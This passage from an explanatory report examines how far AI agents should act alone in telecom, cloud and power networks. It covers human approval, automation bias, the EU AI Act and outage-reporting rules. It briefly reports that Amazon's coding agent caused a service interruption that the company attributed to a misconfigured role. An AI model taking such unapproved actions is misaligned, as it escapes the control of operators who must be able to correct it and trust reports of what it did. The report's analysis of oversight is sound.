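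The agencies advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks and requiring approval for high-impact actions. They probably mean that an agent may propose a high-impact action but not take it alone, since an agent strictly limited to low-risk tasks would never need approval for one. They also recommend widening an agent's authority in stages, so the limit need not be permanent. Until standards mature, though, they want operators to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

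### The operators' case

The main argument for autonomy is that some failures spread faster than people can respond. This is a good argument for automation but a weaker one for language models, because even a single repair attempt took 73 seconds on average in tests of Stratus, too slow for a cascade like the Iberian blackout. Agents do have an advantage over people in failures that develop over several minutes.

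Operators also cite the amount of work as a reason for autonomy. Globe's 63,054 radio faults in ten months come to about 207 a day. At ten minutes each, they would take engineers 35 hours a day, or between four and five shifts. A national operator could staff that, and about two thirds of the faults were power failures, many of which software cannot repair. The argument is stronger when faults come in bursts, because a storm may cause hundreds in an hour and no operator can call in enough engineers to handle them.

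People make dangerous changes too, as the outages at Rogers and Facebook showed. If an agent made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced, requiring manual work would make the network less safe. No operator has yet published a comparison of agents' and staff's mistakes, and suppliers have a commercial interest in the result.

The industry's targets still leave some role for people. Even at Level 4, TM Forum keeps manual review for certain repairs, its 2026 architecture provides for guardrails on agents, and Malaysia's DNB keeps human supervision.

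### Where the two sides disagree

The positions look further apart in general statements than they do for particular repairs:

| Action | What the May 2026 advice implies | What the industry does or proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest the cause of a fault | An agent may do this if the data are not sensitive | Agents already do it |
| Adjust nearby cells to cover for a failed one | Depends on how the operator rates the risk | Globe's software does it automatically |
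| Choose a recovery route after a fibre cut | Probably needs approval | Globe requires a person to confirm |
| Change a filter on incoming routes | Needs approval | Smith and Palin would forbid agents to do it at all |
| Make a familiar repair to a live cloud network | Needs approval if the impact could be high | Azure's agents act alone after a good record on that type of incident |

Some of the apparent conflict comes from treating all automation alike. Nobody proposes that a person approve each action of a protective relay, for example. The May 2026 guidance is mainly about agents built on language models, but an operator can reach Level 4 with other kinds of software.

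The last row shows a real disagreement. The agencies want operators to classify an action by its potential impact, its likelihood of going wrong and whether anyone can reverse it. A good record is evidence only about likelihood, because a repair that could disconnect a region can still do so after 10,000 successes. Rogers overlooked this when its algorithm lowered a change's risk rating because earlier changes had gone well. The agencies have the better argument unless the operator can show that limits outside the agent keep the worst case small. Azure's system has such limits, but Malik does not give their values.

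### Whether human approval protects a network

Approval helps only if the reviewer notices the bad request, and research on visual search suggests that reviewers may miss bad requests more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewing a configuration is a different task, but if the same effect occurs there, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's mistakes as the agent becomes more reliable.

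Reviewers may also trust an automated system over better evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was usually right. Some followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. They also missed events the aid failed to point out. Participants without the aid monitored better.

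Warnings become less effective when they are frequent. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of hospital software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. This was often reasonable because many alerts were unimportant, but a doctor who routinely dismisses alerts may also dismiss an important one. CISA and its partners have a similar concern about AI in control rooms, where false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

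Staff who rely on automation can also lose skills gradually. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand control was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A network engineer who only approves an agent's repairs might likewise remember the commands but lose practice at diagnosis, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. The agencies suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses.

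The usual reply is to require human approval only for rare, high-impact actions, which the agencies also recommend in the May 2026 guidance. Suppose an agent proposes 300 changes during an engineer's eight-hour shift. If the engineer must approve them all, they have 96 seconds for each. If 280 are minor and go ahead after automatic checks, the engineer has 24 minutes for each of the other 20.

The reply is a good one, but it depends on sorting changes correctly, because a dangerous change labelled minor will never reach the engineer. The US air traffic failure began with work at a site so remote that officials expected little or no effect on national airspace. Sorting by the type of action or the importance of the site would have missed the danger, but sorting by what the device can reach would have had a better chance of catching it. A change whose reach nobody can calculate should go to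 a person.

In an emergency, human approval may come too late to contain the failure. A person can instead approve a fixed plan in advance, when there is time to study it, and conventional software can then carry it out in seconds.

Operators could also measure how well approval works. Airport security staff regularly see fake images of weapons among the real scans, which tests their attention and keeps them practised. An operator could plant bad requests among an agent's real ones, block their execution, and count how many the reviewers approve. Without such a test, an operator cannot know what share of bad requests its reviewers catch.

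### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. For infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of electricity, gas, heat and water.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) interpret the high-risk category for critical infrastructure narrowly. The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and a member state must have designated the company using it as a critical entity. AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre would qualify, but AI that manages trouble tickets, optimises a network or predicts its load would not.

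The European Commission's draft is harder to apply to electricity. It classifies AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or grid stability as high-risk. But AI that warns a control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk if it is only one of several precautions and a person decides what to do. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to the harm, though it accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability.

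On this reading, most operations agents in telecom and cloud networks would fall outside the high-risk class. An agent that reroutes traffic protects the service rather than the equipment, and a software outage usually leaves the equipment undamaged.

The amended law leaves more room for doubt. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, excludes AI from the definition of a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety". An agent whose mistake could block a city's emergency calls might meet that test, even if its purpose is to improve the network. The Commission wrote its draft before this text became law, so an operator would be unwise to rely on the draft's examples alone.

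These obligations for high-risk infrastructure systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another delay, because legislators fixed the date instead of tying it to the completion of technical standards.

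Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Existing systems that public authorities use must still comply by August 2030. The exemption suits a pressure sensor that stays the same for ten years, but operators replace language models every few months, and it is unclear whether putting a new model in an old agent counts as a significant change. For safety, it should, because the agent's track record applies only to the model that produced it.

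The Act's article on human oversight requires that people can understand a high-risk system's limits, override it and stop it, and that they stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act does not require approval of every action, even for these systems.

### What operators must report after an outage

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers essential services, including telecom, cloud and energy. Its definition of an incident includes anything that compromises the availability of a service, so it applies to more than attacks. Companies must manage the risks to their systems, and senior managers must approve and oversee the measures. The European Commission has proposed simpler reporting, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Council of the EU had agreed its position. The existing duties still apply until legislators adopt the changes.

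The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid that come closer than the EU rules to requiring a person in charge. Certified operators must staff the control-room positions that keep the grid reliable, so a company cannot leave an agent on duty in their place. But the certification requirement does not mean that a person must approve every command.

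The US Federal Communications Commission has long required telecom providers to report outages that last at least 30 minutes and affect at least 900,000 user-minutes. An outage that cuts off 20,000 users for 40 minutes comes to 800,000 user-minutes, so it would not have to be reported on size alone. Separate triggers cover emergency calls and certain important sites.

| Rule | When an operator or supplier must report | First deadline | What it must explain |
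|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | After a significant incident | 24 hours | The likely root cause, in a later report |
| AI Act | After a serious incident caused by a high-risk system | Two days, if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | The AI system's link to the incident |
| NERC event reporting | After listed events, such as a large loss of customer load | 24 hours or the end of the next business day | What happened |
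| FCC outage reporting | After an outage above the threshold | Two hours, for most telephone networks | The root cause, in a final report within 30 days |

Only the AI Act requires incident reports to cover the part AI played. The duty falls mainly on the system's provider, which may be a supplier or an operator that built its own agent. Many outages would fall outside it, because an agent that optimises a network may not be high-risk, and a disruption that engineers repair in a few hours is hard to call irreversible. A death or serious injury would still trigger a report. The duty can have little effect on infrastructure agents before December 2027, when the high-risk classification begins to apply.

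The other three regimes do not appear to require operators to state specifically that an agent took part. NIS2 requires companies to indicate in their early warning whether they suspect a malicious act, but has no equivalent requirement about AI. An honest account of the root cause would often mention the agent, but the operator has some choice in how to describe it. Amazon attributed the Cost Explorer interruption to a misconfigured role, while employees described a decision by its coding agent. Either answer could satisfy a form that requires only the root cause. Even if an operator reported the agent's role, the public might not learn of it, since the FCC normally keeps outage reports confidential.

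A disclosure rule would also need better records. CISA and its partners recommend that logs identify an AI system separately from any person or ordinary machine. If an agent works under an engineer's login, the operator may be unable to tell whether the agent or the engineer made a change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that with several agents, the record of a decision may be spread across separate logs that are hard to piece together.
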